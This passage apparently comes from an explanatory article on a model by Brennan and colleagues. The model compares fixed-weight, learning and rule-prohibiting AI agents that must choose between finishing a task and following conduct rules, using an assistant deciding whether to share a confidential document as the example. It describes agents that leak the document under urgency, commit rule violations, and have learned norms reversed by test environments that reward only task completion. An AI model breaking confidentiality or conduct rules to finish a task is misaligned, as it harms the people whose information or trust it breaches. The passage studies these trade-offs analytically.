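which is highest when $f = p$. If $p$ is 80 per cent and $m$ is 2, a population with 80 per cent of its copies on the task grows by about 21 per cent per generation in the long run. One that splits evenly stays the same size. One that always chooses the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average.

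An individual copy does better by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, than by following the 80–20 mix, which succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The mix is best for the population only because all the copies share the same risk. If each copy's risk were independent, a population that always chose the task would grow fastest. The model also produces a mixture of behaviours, which suits a large population of agents better than a hospital that can run only one model.

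Brennan and colleagues compare agents that learn this balance with agents that use fixed weights. In their example, an assistant must decide whether to share a confidential document. If an assistant with fixed weights gives any positive weight to the value of the task, it will almost certainly share the document when the request is urgent enough, even if people never reward it for doing so. An agent that learns instead counts how often people have rewarded the task in each kind of situation. If they have rewarded it in $k$ of the $n$ cases the agent has met, the agent chooses the task with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This probability depends only on how often people approve, so raising the stakes doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

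In a simulated environment with 144 situations, a population with the best fixed weights fell behind the fastest possible growth by about 7 per cent per generation. A population that learned fell behind by about 0.5 per cent after 20,000 generations, though it needed about 1,260 generations to overtake the population with fixed weights. This comparison covers only fixed-weight agents that had to use the same two weights in every situation. Brennan and colleagues point out that an agent with a single score for each action could behave exactly like the learner if the scores changed with experience.

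Later rewards can also undo learned weights. After 100 cases in which people rewarded only good conduct, 100 cases in a test environment that rewards only finishing the task are enough to reverse the agent's usual choice. After only 12 of those test cases, the agent is more likely than not to have committed its first violation. Brennan and colleagues also stress that selection can reproduce the trade-offs an environment rewards but can't establish that they are appropriate. The counts record the judgements of whoever hands out the rewards, and those people may not represent everyone the system affects.

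A strict prohibition can't be unlearned, even if it is wrong. When people never reward the task, the learner still breaks the rule 4.5 times on average over 139 cases, while an agent with a built-in prohibition never does. If people reward the task in 5 per cent of cases, a population with the prohibition dies out after 20 cases on average, while a population that learns survives in the model. To choose between a prohibition and learning, the designer has to judge how likely the rule is to be right and how much harm a single violation would do.
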